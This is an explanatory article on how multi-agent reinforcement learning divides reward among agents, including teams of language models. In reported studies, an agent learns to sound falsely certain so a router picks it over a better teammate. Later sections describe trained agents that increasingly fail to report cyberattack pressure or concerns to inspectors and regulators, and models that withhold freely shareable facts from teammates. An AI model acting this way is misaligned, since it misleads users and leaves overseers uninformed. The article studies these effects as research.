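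The researchers also used a football game in which five players attacked a scripted team. The team reward was 1 for a goal, while individual rewards covered positioning, shooting, passing and keeping the ball. With individual rewards alone, players scored more goals at first, but their scoring declined after about 15 million training steps as they found other ways to earn points. IRAT averaged six goals per match within 5 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 20 million. Players trained only on the team reward eventually scored about as often as IRAT's, but took nearly all of the 50 million steps. Adding the two rewards together gave quick early progress but a worse final result.

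Players dribbled into the penalty area and shot, which was enough to beat the scripted opponents. No method produced a team that preferred to pass, even though players received individual rewards for good passes, so their higher scores did not come from helping each other more.

The same work also tested agents that trained on individual rewards first and then switched abruptly to the team reward. In football, they scored more after the switch, but in a game where predators had to catch prey together, they gradually forgot what they had learned. The likely reason is that goals were common enough to learn from, while joint catches were too rare. If so, raising the mixing weight, as OpenAI's schedule did, works only once agents are good enough to earn the team reward fairly often.

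IRAT also needs the individual policy to produce some examples of helping. In Wang's tests, individual rewards at least brought agents to the right place, but in Cleanup, rewarding agents for their own output draws them away from the river. The team policy might then get too few examples of cleaning to learn its value. Wang and colleagues did not test a game like this.

### Newer mixtures

People designed the individual rewards for OpenAI Five and IRAT by hand. *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns individual rewards from the team's results. The program compares the outcomes of whole episodes and fits a team score with one part for each agent, which then supplies that agent's reward. An agent can earn credit for an act that brings it no direct gain if such acts tend to accompany better team results. But each part depends only on what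 that agent sees and does, and the weights that combine the parts never change with the situation. The method would therefore have difficulty giving a third rover more credit for reaching a site where two are already waiting, unless that rover can see them.

Some teams of language models still learn from a fixed mixture of shared and individual rewards. *MAS-OPD* (2026) compares its own training method with several reinforcement-learning methods, most of which add a team reward to a separate score for each agent's role, with both on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted equally. Each agent receives the full team reward, so however many agents there are, an agent gains by helping whenever its help raises the team reward by more than it lowers its own score. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a different mixture in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which adds a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay to the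 team's reward. Avalon-M1 itself trains every agent on one shared reward with no individual credit.

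## Language models trained only when their answer is chosen

In some systems, several language models answer the same question separately, a program called a router picks one of the answers, and only that answer receives a score. The simplest training rule gives that score to the chosen model and nothing to the others. This rule, called winner-take-all, is a kind of ranking reward. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) worked out exactly how far it leads agents away from the team's goal.

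### Paid for being picked

Their example has two agents and one question. The router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a right answer scores 1. If agent 1 were absent, the router would have to pick agent 2. The table gives averages over the router's choice.

| Who is right | Team's score | Agent 1's pay under winner-take-all | Agent 1's marginal contribution | What agent 2 loses |
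|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Only agent 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

When both are right, the team scores 1 with or without agent 1, so agent 1 contributes nothing. Winner-take-all still gives it a reward of 0.8, all of it taken from agent 2, which would have received 1 alone and now receives 0.2. In every row, agent 1's reward is its contribution plus what agent 2 loses. In the last row, agent 1's wrong answer lowers the team's score by 0.8, but agent 1 receives 0, the same as if it had stayed out.

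Excess reward distorts learning only if the agent can affect how much it gets. Suppose the router favours confident answers, and on some type of question agent 1 is right 60% of the time and agent 2 is right 90% of the time. If agent 1 admits its doubts, the router picks each agent half the time, and the team scores 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75. If agent 1 sounds certain, the router picks it 80% of the time, and the team scores 0.66. But agent 1's reward rises from 0.30 to 0.48, so it learns to sound certain. Winner-take-all reward therefore discourages agent 1 from helping by admitting doubt, which would send more questions to a teammate who is more likely to be right.

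Ben-Gal and Tong's theorem covers the general case. Let J be the team's expected score and Uᵢ the part of it that agent i receives under winner-take-all, so that the Us add up to J. Let ∇ᵢ stand for the gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as agent i's policy changes. Winner-take-all follows ∇ᵢUᵢ when it should follow ∇ᵢJ, and the difference is the bias:

bᵢ = ∇ᵢUᵢ − ∇ᵢJ = −∇ᵢ(sum of Uⱼ over all the other agents).

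The bias equals the return that the agent takes from its competitors. In the example, sounding certain raises agent 1's return by 0.18 and lowers the team's score by 0.09. Agent 2 loses the difference, 0.27.

The bias is zero when no feature of its answers that agent i can learn to change is correlated with its competitors' expected return. This always holds if the other agents' chances of being picked don't depend on what agent i writes, for example when the router picks at random or picks agent 1 with a fixed probability of 80%. A router that rates the answers generally creates a bias.

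A good router makes the bias less harmful. If the router reliably prefers better answers and the agents' scores are independent, winner-take-all reward pushes an agent towards better answers at least as strongly as team reward does. But it also rewards the agent for mastering questions that its teammate already answers correctly, which adds nothing to the team's score and may reduce how much the agent improves on questions that the teammate gets wrong.

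### The same direction with less noise

Giving every agent the score of the chosen answer removes the bias, because this is a team reward. But each agent's updates then depend on its teammates' luck and on the router's. A designer can reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline B from the score G. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that

average of Ψᵢ × (G − Bᵢ) = ∇ᵢJ,

where Ψᵢ is the change in agent i's policy that would make the answer it just gave more likely. The condition is that, for a given question, the expected baseline is the same whatever agent i wrote. Making some answers more likely makes others less likely, so an equal push on every answer cancels out. The original difference reward relies on the same cancellation. In a routed system, the score that the other answers would have earned without agent i is a valid baseline, because the agents write separately.

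As in the warehouse, this kind of credit gives an agent the same average push towards helping as team reward does. Its only possible advantage over team reward is lower noise, which lets the agent take larger steps in training.

Whether the noise falls depends on the baseline. Ben-Gal and Tong split the noise in the update into a part that no baseline removes, a part that grows with the distance from the best baseline, and a part that comes from chance and estimation error. Even a good baseline can increase the total noise if estimating it adds more noise than the baseline removes.

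### Three agents, then nine

Ben-Gal and Tong tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They first trained three copies of Llama-3.2-3B with different instructions, together with a router that learned which answers to pick. Before training, the agents solved 51% to 61% of the problems.

Only the picked answer received a grade, so the program had to estimate what the others would have scored. The usual correction divides by the probability that the router would pick a given answer. As the router grew more confident, some of these probabilities became very small and the estimates varied widely. Early in training, the updates were 1.9 times as noisy as with team reward, and by the end they were 15.4 times as noisy. With exact contributions, they would have been 0.37 times as noisy as with team reward, on average.

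The researchers then left that division out of the baseline. They also used the share of other answers with the same final number to guess whether an answer was right. This cut the noise to 0.73 times that of team reward, but it didn't improve training. Over seven runs of each method, accuracy rose by an average of 4.6 points with team reward, 3.3 with the quieter signal and 3.4 with the noisier one. Chance could explain these differences.

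Contribution signals remove the noise that other agents' luck adds to team reward, and larger teams have more of this noise. In teams whose router picked at random, one of the contribution signals was 0.41 times as noisy as team reward with three agents and 0.09 times as noisy with nine. For the main test, each team of nine had three untrained agents and two sets of three identical copies. Within each set, one copy learned from team reward, one from winner-take-all and one from estimated contribution. All three saw the same questions and the same picked answers. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, at the three learning rates (the size of each update) that the researchers had chosen for the test.

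| Learning rate | Team reward | Winner-take-all | Estimated contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | +0.3 | +2.1 | +4.6 |
| 0.00001 | +2.8 | +6.5 | +4.9 |
| 0.00002 | −11.7 | +2.4 | +8.3 |

The copy that learned from estimated contribution beat the team-reward copy in 24 of 30 comparisons (p = 0.000075). At the highest of these rates, four of the ten team-reward copies ended more than five points below where they started, while none of the contribution copies did. With each signal at its best rate, the contribution copies gained 5.5 points more than the team-reward copies, though the 95% interval runs from 0.1 to 20.

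Winner-take-all did well here because the router picked at random, which removes winner-take-all's bias. It was also about a third as noisy as team reward. Estimated contribution beat winner-take-all in 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance. With a random router, an agent can't affect its teammates' results, so the experiment isolates the effect of noise but gives agents no way to help each other.

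Winner-take-all training did measurable harm only in eight small artificial systems. In each, three agents chose among three actions, and every action had a fixed reward and a fixed weight in the router's choice. On a scale from 0 for the starting policy to 1 for the best possible one, training on team reward averaged 0.99 and winner-take-all averaged 0.85, doing worse in all eight systems. With the three language models and the learned router, the measured bias was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The bias follows from the mathematics, but nobody has yet shown how much it harms the performance of a team of language models.

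### Why one number per agent is not enough

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that you can give each agent a fixed worth and add these up to get the worth of any group only if each agent adds the same amount whoever else is present. For example, if two agents each score 0 alone and 1 together, their fixed worths must both be 0 but also add up to 1, which is impossible.

Otherwise an agent's contribution depends on its teammates. In the pair, agent 1 adds 0 to an empty team and 1 to a team containing agent 2. Similarly, a third rover adds 10 to a site where the first added nothing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, is an agent's average contribution over every order in which the team could assemble, which is one half for each agent in the pair. This average can still be a valid training signal, but it doesn't give the value of each smaller group.

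Even when the teammates are settled, the designer must decide what to put in place of the agent's work. The designer can remove the work or replace it with something else the same agent might have written. Suppose one model writes a plan and a second model solves the problem. The second model is right 60% of the time with no plan, 50% with an average plan and 75% with one particular plan. That plan's credit is 0.15 compared with no plan and 0.25 compared with an average one. A plan that leads to 25% accuracy gets −0.35 and −0.25, respectively.

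Both comparisons rank the plans in the same order, and their credits differ by 0.10 for every plan. That gap is the harm an average plan does compared with no plan. By the baseline result, the gap doesn't bias what the planner learns, but it matters when comparing credit between agents or deciding whether the team needs a planner.

### Removing a message, masking a worker, re-running the team

Three methods from 2026 apply these ideas to language models that do read each other's work.

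*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* credits one model for how much its message improves another model's answer. A Thinker writes out reasoning, and a Solver reads it and answers the question. The Solver also answers the same question without the Thinker's message, and the Thinker's credit is the difference between the two scores. The Solver can't be credited in the same way, because without it there would be no answer. It instead learns from a blend of its scores with and without the message. The score with the message gets slightly more weight when the Thinker has been useful. If messages raised accuracy by 5 points on average and the credit had a standard deviation of 0.4, that weight would be 0.53, and almost half of the Solver's reward would still come from how well it answers without help.

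A later step also makes the Thinker's credit much less meaningful. The program samples four attempts at each question, pairs each with a separate solo answer, and subtracts the four attempts' average credit from each one's credit. Suppose all four of the Thinker's messages lead to right answers, while two of the four solo answers are right. The two messages that happen to be paired with wrong solo answers get positive credit and the other two get negative credit, though all four worked equally well. Under team reward with the same subtraction, all four would get zero. The solo scores therefore add noise to the Thinker's updates, and it isn't clear that the Thinker's counterfactual produced CCPO's gains.

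Those gains are small. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, four models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher with CCPO than with team reward, or 5 to 11 more problems solved. Each figure comes from a single run. On another test, AMC23, one model improved from 25% to 35% and another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, one model scored 84.4% on MATH500 with CCPO and 87.0% with team reward. CCPO also used more computation.

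*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, which trains a planner that splits a question into subtasks and workers that search for answers with tools. One model plays all the roles. To calculate a worker's credit after a run, the program masks that worker's part alone, scores the result again and measures how much the score drops. The planner's credit is based on the average of its workers' positive credits. Each agent's full reward also includes the team's score and a reward for valid tool calls. The tool-call reward resembles an own-output reward because a valid call counts whether or not it was useful. SHARP is named after the Shapley value, but it removes each worker only once and doesn't average over groups.

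Masking one worker while keeping everything else in place can miss help that passes through a teammate. Suppose the first worker finds a person's name and the planner uses it to write the second worker's question. If the program masks the first worker but keeps that question and its answer, the final answer may still be right, in which case the first worker gets no marginal credit. The same can happen to a fire crew whose early fireline protects a later step. The first worker's reward still includes the team's score, which gives it some incentive to keep helping.

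Across four sets of research questions, SHARP averaged 32.56%, compared with 30.81% for MATPO, a similar planner-and-worker system trained on one shared reward. Most of the lead came from MuSiQue, where questions take several steps to answer and SHARP scored 50.76% to MATPO's 47.00%. On FRAMES, the scores were 37.29% and 37.10%. SHARP also adds the tool reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of marginal credit. A further test on MuSiQue separated SHARP's parts better, with scores of 47.60% when only the planner received marginal credit, 48.00% when only the workers did, and 50.76% when both did.

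*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes C3, a method that replaces a message and runs the rest of the team again. In a two-agent team, the first agent, the Reasoner, writes two alternative plans, and the second, the Actor, attempts the problem four times with each. If one plan leads to three right answers and the other to one, their credits are 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5. Because later agents respond to the new message, this credit includes help that passes through them.

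The re-run is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the saved text contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has changed a live website, restoring the text doesn't restore the website. When the saved text is complete, C3 can also be used to check learned critics. Chen and colleagues compared a critic's ranking of alternative messages with the ranking from 16 re-runs of each message. As in the wildfire simulator, the critic ranked individual actions poorly. Its rank correlation was 0.29, compared with 0.69 for C3 with four re-runs. The correlation between two separate sets of 16 re-runs was only 0.73.

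C3's reported gain over team reward on MATH500 is larger than CCPO's. With answers limited to 512 tokens (word fragments), the two-agent team trained with C3 scored 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every agent the team's score, and 69.3% for MAPPO with a critic, all averaged over five training runs. On GSM8K, C3 and MAGRPO both scored 93.4%, but the team had little room to improve there.

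Much of the lead on MATH500 probably comes from learning to finish within 512 tokens. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the untrained team already scored 88.5%, C3 reached 89.5%, and MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. That comparison used only one trained model per method. C3 needed 37% fewer training tokens than MAPPO and 44% fewer than MAGRPO because it reuses the text before each replaced message.

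### Measuring whether the message helped

For all three methods, the reported gains over team reward are in task scores. No experiment tests whether an agent keeps helping when helping hurts its own work. The Thinker, the Reasoner and the workers each have only one job, producing text for someone else, so doing it well doesn't hurt any other work of theirs. In the warehouse, by contrast, A had to give up a parcel to clear the aisle.

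There is some evidence for each method on whether agents use one another's work. The researchers trained the Thinker and Solver with CCPO, then removed the Thinker and tested the Solver alone. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 61.0% to 56.4% for the smallest of three models, and by 1.4 and 1.6 points for the other two. The Thinker's messages were therefore useful, but we would need the same test on teams trained with team reward to tell whether CCPO made them more useful.

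*Who Deserves the Reward?* counts a worker as useful if removing it would turn a right answer wrong, and as harmful if removing it would turn a wrong answer right. With SHARP, the share of useful workers rose from 11.03% to 12.96%, and the share of harmful ones fell from 5.48% to 4.40%. Of the three measures, this comes closest to a helping rate, but it uses the same credit that SHARP trains on, so it misses whatever that credit misses. About 83% of workers appeared to make no difference. Some were surely redundant, but this group would also include any worker whose finding was preserved in a teammate's question.

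Chen and colleagues define a measure called influence, which is how much the choice of an earlier message changes what later agents write. If it is near zero, the later agents are ignoring the message. A high value doesn't mean the message helped, since a misleading plan can also have a lot of influence. Chen and colleagues use influence to study credit in untrained teams, and they compare the training methods by accuracy and cost.

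They also found that help from early in a long chain is hard to detect. They re-ran each of four alternative messages four times, split the re-runs in half, and checked whether both halves ranked the messages the same way. For the first agent, the rank correlation between the halves was 0.64 in a chain of two agents and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The first agent in the longer chain only restated the problem, and its alternative messages led to almost equally good results. Noise in the final score hid any remaining differences, so even an exact counterfactual gave that agent almost nothing to learn from.

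## Avalon-M1, a team of language-model agents trained on one shared reward

In *Avalon-M1*, published in November 2026, the company General Reasoning trained teams of up to nine language-model agents to work on a task together. All the agents learned from the team's total score, and the company did not try to measure what each one contributed. In a chain of ten agents, by comparison, even repeated re-runs were not enough to measure the first agent's contribution.

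### How one score trains nine agents

One agent acts as chief executive. It reads the task, hires up to eight specialists and gives each a role, such as data engineer or verifier. All agents run on the same weights, so a verifier differs from the chief only in its instructions and what it has read since. They share files, an archive of documents and a message board, and any agent can read everything a teammate has read or written.

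General Reasoning started from an open 120-billion-parameter model by NVIDIA and fine-tuned it on about 38,000 examples. It then ran 200 updates of reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from rebuilding software libraries to betting on sport. Sixteen separate teams attempted each task. The program added up the rewards of all the agents on a team, subtracted the average of the 16 team totals, and applied the result to every token the team's agents had written.

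Suppose four of the 16 teams solve a task and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so every token in the four successful runs gets +0.75 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.25, before rescaling. A specialist that spent a successful run posting jokes gets the same +0.75 as the one that found the bug. Jokes turn up at the same rate in failed runs as in successful ones, so their credit averages out to zero, but only over many runs.

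General Reasoning could have rewarded the agents separately. In its environments, rewards come from particular tool calls, such as one that runs the tests, so the program has a record of which agent's call produced each reward. Giving each agent only the rewards from its own calls would be an own-output reward. The agent that ran the tests would get all of the reward, and a reviewer that had told it what to fix would get none.

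Besides the shared reward, agents received two small individual penalties. An agent lost 0.1 per token for a turn with a garbled tool call and 0.05 per token for a call that returned an error. These penalties depended on how cleanly the agent used its tools, regardless of what it contributed to the team.

A shared score doesn't by itself encourage agents to divide up the work, since one agent that does everything in sequence can earn as much as a team that finishes sooner. General Reasoning therefore stopped each run at a time limit and counted only what the team had earned by then. The limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. General Reasoning also penalised teams that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the agents did not have to discover for themselves that hiring was worthwhile.

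General Reasoning left out per-agent credit partly to establish a simple baseline, because nobody knew whether a shared reward alone could train a team of language models. Under a shared reward, teammates' actions add noise to each agent's learning signal. With nine equal and independent agents, training needs about nine times as many runs as it would with a clean individual score. General Reasoning used large batches to reduce the effect of this noise, starting at 3,200 runs per update and rising to 14,400. It doubts that this approach alone would work for hundreds of agents.

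Calculating each specialist's exact marginal contribution would have added about 115,000 runs to an update of 14,400, because every team had eight specialists and each would have had to be removed in turn. Some of those added runs would have lasted five hours.

### Freezing the subagents

Developers of other large systems took different approaches. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a model that splits a task among subagents, up to 100 of them according to Kimi's release note. Training changes only the orchestrator, the agent that hands out the work. The subagents are copies of an earlier version of the model with fixed weights.

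The Kimi Team froze the subagents because it saw no reliable way to divide the credit among them. Whether the final answer is right doesn't show which subagents did their part well. The team also expected training all the agents at once to be unstable. With the subagents frozen, the orchestrator's training treats their reports like other outside information, such as search results.

A frozen subagent can't learn to stop helping or to help better, so the orchestrator has to learn when to delegate. With only a reward for the final answer, orchestrators tended to fall back on doing everything themselves, so the Kimi Team added a bonus for creating subagents. An orchestrator could earn that bonus by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the team added another for subtasks that the subagents finished. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for the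 task itself.

The Kimi Team also accounted for time by limiting "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, the stage takes 21 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 10 steps reduces the total to 11. On broad searches, the swarm scored 79.0% on a measure of how accurately the model found the requested items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, and cut the waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5.

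That comparison doesn't show that freezing the subagents was necessary, because the single agent had none to train. General Reasoning's result makes it seem less likely that freezing is needed, at least for teams of nine.

Another option is the collaboration bonus that *Avalon-M1* reports for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Whether it produces useful help depends on what it rewards. If it rewarded agents for the number of messages they sent, for example, they could learn to send pointless ones.

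*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) describes a research system that trains the main agent and its subagents together, as General Reasoning did, but divides the team's credit among the subagents according to how much their reports contributed. This makes it more similar to marginal-contribution methods for language models, such as SHARP, than to a flat team reward.

### Offers of help and peer review

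General Reasoning searched the agents' reasoning and messages for signs of helping. In teams with at least two specialists, a specialist planned or offered to help a teammate in 10% of runs early in training and about 60% near the end. The share of runs with at least one peer review, meaning a message in which an agent judges a teammate's work and gives a verdict, rose from 40% to 67%.

The average run also grew from 1.3 to 2.5 hours, which gave agents more time to make at least one offer or write at least one review. If the hourly rate of offers had stayed constant, the 10% would have grown to about 18%, so longer runs explain only a small part of that rise. By the same calculation, the 40% for reviews would have grown to about 63%, so longer runs would account for most of the rise to 67%.

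The evidence that reviewing increased is stronger. By the end of training, agents wrote and read 2,900 tokens of review per hour, up from 900. Reviewing roles grew from 13% to 26% of hires. On benchmarks outside the training set, 64% to 87% of the final model's teams included a review.

Some reviews clearly changed what the team did. In one mathematics task, a critic found a counterexample to a lemma in a teammate's proof, and the team submitted another agent's proof, which got full marks. In a betting task, an analyst tested a colleague's model on unseen data and found that it lost 4.4% of the money staked. The chief then told the team to stop trading. Other reviews were wrong, such as one that disputed a chemist's correct reading of a molecule.

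The evidence on offers of help is thinner. General Reasoning counted what specialists planned or proposed, but did not measure how often they followed through or whether the help was useful. Its examples do become more specific with training. In an early one, a specialist asked in general terms whether it could take on some of the work. In a later one, a specialist on a betting team noticed that the shared folder contained no model yet and asked the teammate responsible how the work was going and whether they needed help.

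On long tasks, teams that spent almost no time on coordination scored below average, and so did teams that spent more than 40% of their working time on it. Teams with a budget of two to four specialists did best at 5–15%, and teams with larger budgets at 15–20%. Harder tasks may demand more coordination and also produce lower scores, so this doesn't prove that the extra messages lowered the scores. Still, the excess coordination resembles the surplus of cleaners in Cleanup under full sharing.

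The teams also reorganised so that some agents' main job was to help others. Early in training, 71% of opening plans for software projects gave each specialist its own component to build. By the end only 36% did, and in 49% one agent wrote most of the code while others tested and reviewed it. If each agent had been rewarded for the code it wrote itself, those testers and reviewers would have received very little reward.

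### Better at dividing work, no better at coding

The average score across 16 benchmarks and all team sizes rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after it. The trained model did better with up to eight hires than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and its average gain across all 16 was 3.6 points. NVIDIA's own model built on the same base, which had never trained in this setting, did worse as a team than alone on 12 of the 16.

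A team also uses far more computation than one agent, so General Reasoning ran two further comparisons. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as much as the team. In the other, eight agents worked with no way to communicate, and another copy of the model picked one of their answers.

| Benchmark | One agent | One agent, as much text as the team | Eight separate agents | Team with up to eight hires |
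|---|---|---|---|---|
| JobBench (professional work) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| DRACO-Internal (research reports) | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| IMO-ProofBench-Advanced (proofs) | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| BrowseComp-Internal (web search) | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Hard (coding) | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |

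The eight separate agents are the most useful comparison here, because they had no way to help each other. Across the 14 benchmarks with this comparison, the team scored less than a point higher on average. It scored much higher on tasks that required dividing the work or combining the results, as in JobBench, but lower where one lucky attempt out of eight was enough, as in web search. The team had a clearer advantage in speed, reaching similar average scores nearly twice as fast as the separate agents and about three times as fast as the single agent that had to write as much.

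Teams of eight did not help on coding. The SWE-Bench figures are noisy because the test has only 51 tasks, so the drop from 27.5% to 23.5% is a difference of two tasks. A team with two hires solved four more tasks than the single agent. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent beat teams of every size, and on ProgramBench, which asks for whole programs, eight hires added only 0.6 points. Agents that edit the same code can easily interfere with each other, and fixing one bug often leaves little for the others to do.

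### What the missing comparison leaves open

General Reasoning did not train any version with per-agent credit, so its experiment shows that a team can learn useful ways of working together without it, but not that team reward is better. Agents trained with good marginal-contribution credit might have learned faster, helped each other just as much, or both.

The rise in helping also has possible causes besides the shared score. The deadline made parallel work valuable, the penalty for hiring too few specialists guaranteed teammates to help, and the base model had been trained on a great deal of text about how people behave in offices. To isolate the effect of the shared score, a second run could keep the deadline, penalty and base model the same but give each reward only to the agent whose tool call earned it. If the account of own-output reward in the earlier cases is right, reviews and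 offers of help should decline in that run, or at least grow more slowly.

### Lazy agents

The standard objection to team reward is that some agents stop contributing. This can happen when one agent learns something useful first and the other agent's clumsy attempts get in its way, so the second agent learns to keep still. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues called this the lazy agent problem in their 2017 work on value decomposition, a method that splits the team's predicted score into one part for each agent.

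Suppose robot A succeeds at a task 80% of the time when B stands aside, and 60% of the time when B tries to help without knowing how. The bracket in B's update rule is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so B learns to stand aside, even if the two could reach 95% once B had practised. Marginal contribution doesn't solve this, because it ranks B's two choices in the same order as team reward does. An own-output reward might keep B practising if it gave B credit for its early attempts.

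This makes laziness different from free-riding, where a robot parks in a corner to save effort. The lazy agent's attempts do hurt the team at that moment, and the credit rule reflects this accurately, but the rule has no way to credit the practice the agent gets from trying.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how developers train teams of language models, also describes free-riding under shared reward. It adds that uniform credit becomes more diffuse as it spreads over more agents and events. Of the entries Zhang tagged by reward type, 15 mix different kinds of reward and 10 use a purely shared one.

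Avalon-M1's agents had some reason to idle, because waiting for messages carried no penalty, while every tool call carried a small risk of an error penalty. Larger teams did produce less per member. On long tasks, total lines of code grew roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists wrote about 2.3 times as much as one, or 29% as much each. Each of the eight also took about two-thirds as many turns as a lone specialist.

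Much of this is probably not laziness. Many of the tasks had a fixed target, such as rebuilding a particular library, and eight agents don't need eight times the code to do that. The exponent was 0.66 for open-ended tasks and 0.31 for tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. The count of specialists also leaves out the chief. General Reasoning calculates that if output grew in proportion to the whole team, including the chief, the exponent would be about 0.73. The exponent for open-ended tasks isn't far below that, so widespread idling on those tasks is unlikely. Lines of code are also a poor measure of a tester's work.

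The shared weights probably protected Avalon-M1 from the laziness that Sunehag and colleagues described. No specialist could fall behind the chief in skill, because anything one agent learned was available to all at the next update. A specialist could still learn to do nothing in a particular role, since its instructions specify which role it has. Teams of different models with separate weights lack this protection.

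### Team reward on StarCraft

The best evidence that plain team reward can compete with credit-assignment methods comes from StarCraft, the game in which Foerster and colleagues tested COMA, which estimates each unit's contribution. According to *Avalon-M1*, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) and Yu and colleagues (2022) trained units on the team reward alone, using PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm behind MAPPO. On the same benchmarks, these units performed as well as those trained with methods designed for credit assignment, including counterfactual baselines and value decomposition. General Reasoning cites this result as a reason to try team reward on language models.

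The result fits the wildfire experiments, where exact marginal contribution beat team reward but learned credit did not. The StarCraft methods also learned their estimates of credit, because they had no simulator that could replay each battle with one unit removed. So the StarCraft finding is good evidence that estimated credit is often not worth the effort, but much weaker evidence against exact credit.

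The comparison that *Avalon-M1* describes has other limits. The units shared one set of parameters, as General Reasoning's agents do. Shooting at the enemy in these battles usually helps the whole side, so a unit that learns to fight well has already learned most of what makes a good teammate. Win rates also don't measure how often a unit gave something up for another.

### Cooperation when the payoffs are separate

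General Reasoning also had the model, at various stages of training, play games in which each agent had its own payoff. The model was not trained on any of these games.

In a public-goods game, each agent decides how much of its endowment to put into a common pool. Agents gave about half at step 50 of training, 81% at step 100, only 31% at step 150, and a little over 50% by the end. The later versions still gave generously in the first round, but in 71% of games from step 150 onwards nobody gave anything in the last round, compared with 23% of games at step 100. When agents could punish each other, they gave 94–97% throughout training.

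In the stag hunt, eight agents choose between a hare, which guarantees a small payoff, and a stag, which pays more but only if at least six of them choose it. The share that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. Like the rover problem, this one is tightly coupled. If each of the other seven agents independently chooses the stag 56% of the time, an agent that also chooses it succeeds only about one time in three. When some agents choose the hare, it therefore makes sense for the rest to do the same.

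The agents' reasoning fits this. Almost all of them came to mention the safety of the guaranteed payoff, but they did not talk about self-interest any more than before. This caution may come from the training itself. For long-term wealth-building tasks, General Reasoning used a rule designed to make agents more risk-averse, but it did not test whether that caution carried over to the stag hunt.

In another scenario, eight crew members were running out of air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could live. Enough agents left in every game up to step 190. At step 200, in two games out of 30, the crew drew lots, most of the agents drawn declined to leave, and the air ran out with almost everyone still aboard. One agent said it was happy to leave if the group thought it should, then waited for the group to decide.

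Training did not make every behavior worse. Agents that shared a fishery asked for roughly the sustainable amount at every stage of training, and the stock never collapsed. When two teams could spend tokens on harming each other, the share they spent that way fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to 10–12%. But agents mostly kept the tokens they saved or gave them to their own team, and they never put more than 1% into a pool that would have benefited both teams.

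### Fewer reports to people outside

General Reasoning also tested whether agents would alert humans to a problem. In one scenario, the agents could override the human committee in charge of them. None of the 2,400 agents did, but the share of runs in which agents reported concerns to an independent inspector fell from 100% at step 50 to at most 7% from step 100 onwards. In a second scenario, other agents pressed them to join a cyberattack. They refused, but the share of runs in which any of them told the evaluation team about it fell from 77% to zero.

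In the third scenario, engineers were asked to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every stage. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to 36–38%, returned to 68% at step 190 and ended at 53%.

General Reasoning suggests that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it. The same mechanism keeps an agent from helping its teammates when it is rewarded only for its own output. The team's score counts only what the team produces, so it gives no credit for helping people outside the team. A report to an inspector adds nothing to that score and takes time from a team working to a deadline.

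The experiments don't isolate this cause, and it doesn't easily explain why reports to the regulator recovered, since training didn't reward those either. General Reasoning plans to test the idea by rewarding agents for reporting to people outside the team.

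## Language models that withhold information when sharing is free

In the warehouse, robot A could radio B about an open route without losing any time. A reward based only on A's own output gave it no reason either to send the message or to withhold it. Language models already have habits from earlier training, so researchers can put them in A's position and observe what they do without training them further. In such an experiment, the reward is only described in the agents' instructions.

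In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested eight models from 2025 in a setting where sharing information was free. Several shared far less than they could have, even though they were instructed to work for the group.

### Ten agents and a hundred facts

Ten copies of one model play employees of a company for 20 rounds. They start with 100 facts, such as a department's budget, divided among them. Each agent always has two open tasks, each task needs four particular facts, and a public directory lists who holds each fact. On its turn, an agent can ask for facts, send facts and hand in finished tasks as often as it likes. An agent that sends a fact keeps its own copy. Handing in a task adds $10,000 to an agent's revenue and sending a fact adds nothing, but the instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

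As a benchmark, Yadav and colleagues wrote a script that asks every holder for every missing fact, answers every request truthfully and submits tasks immediately. It completed 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many, Claude Sonnet 4 65%, o3-mini 50%, and o3, which is more capable than o3-mini, only 17%. Across the eight models, performance had almost no correlation with a public rating of general ability (r = 0.16). With so few models, though, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so this result is weak evidence about capable models in general.

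### Unwilling or unable

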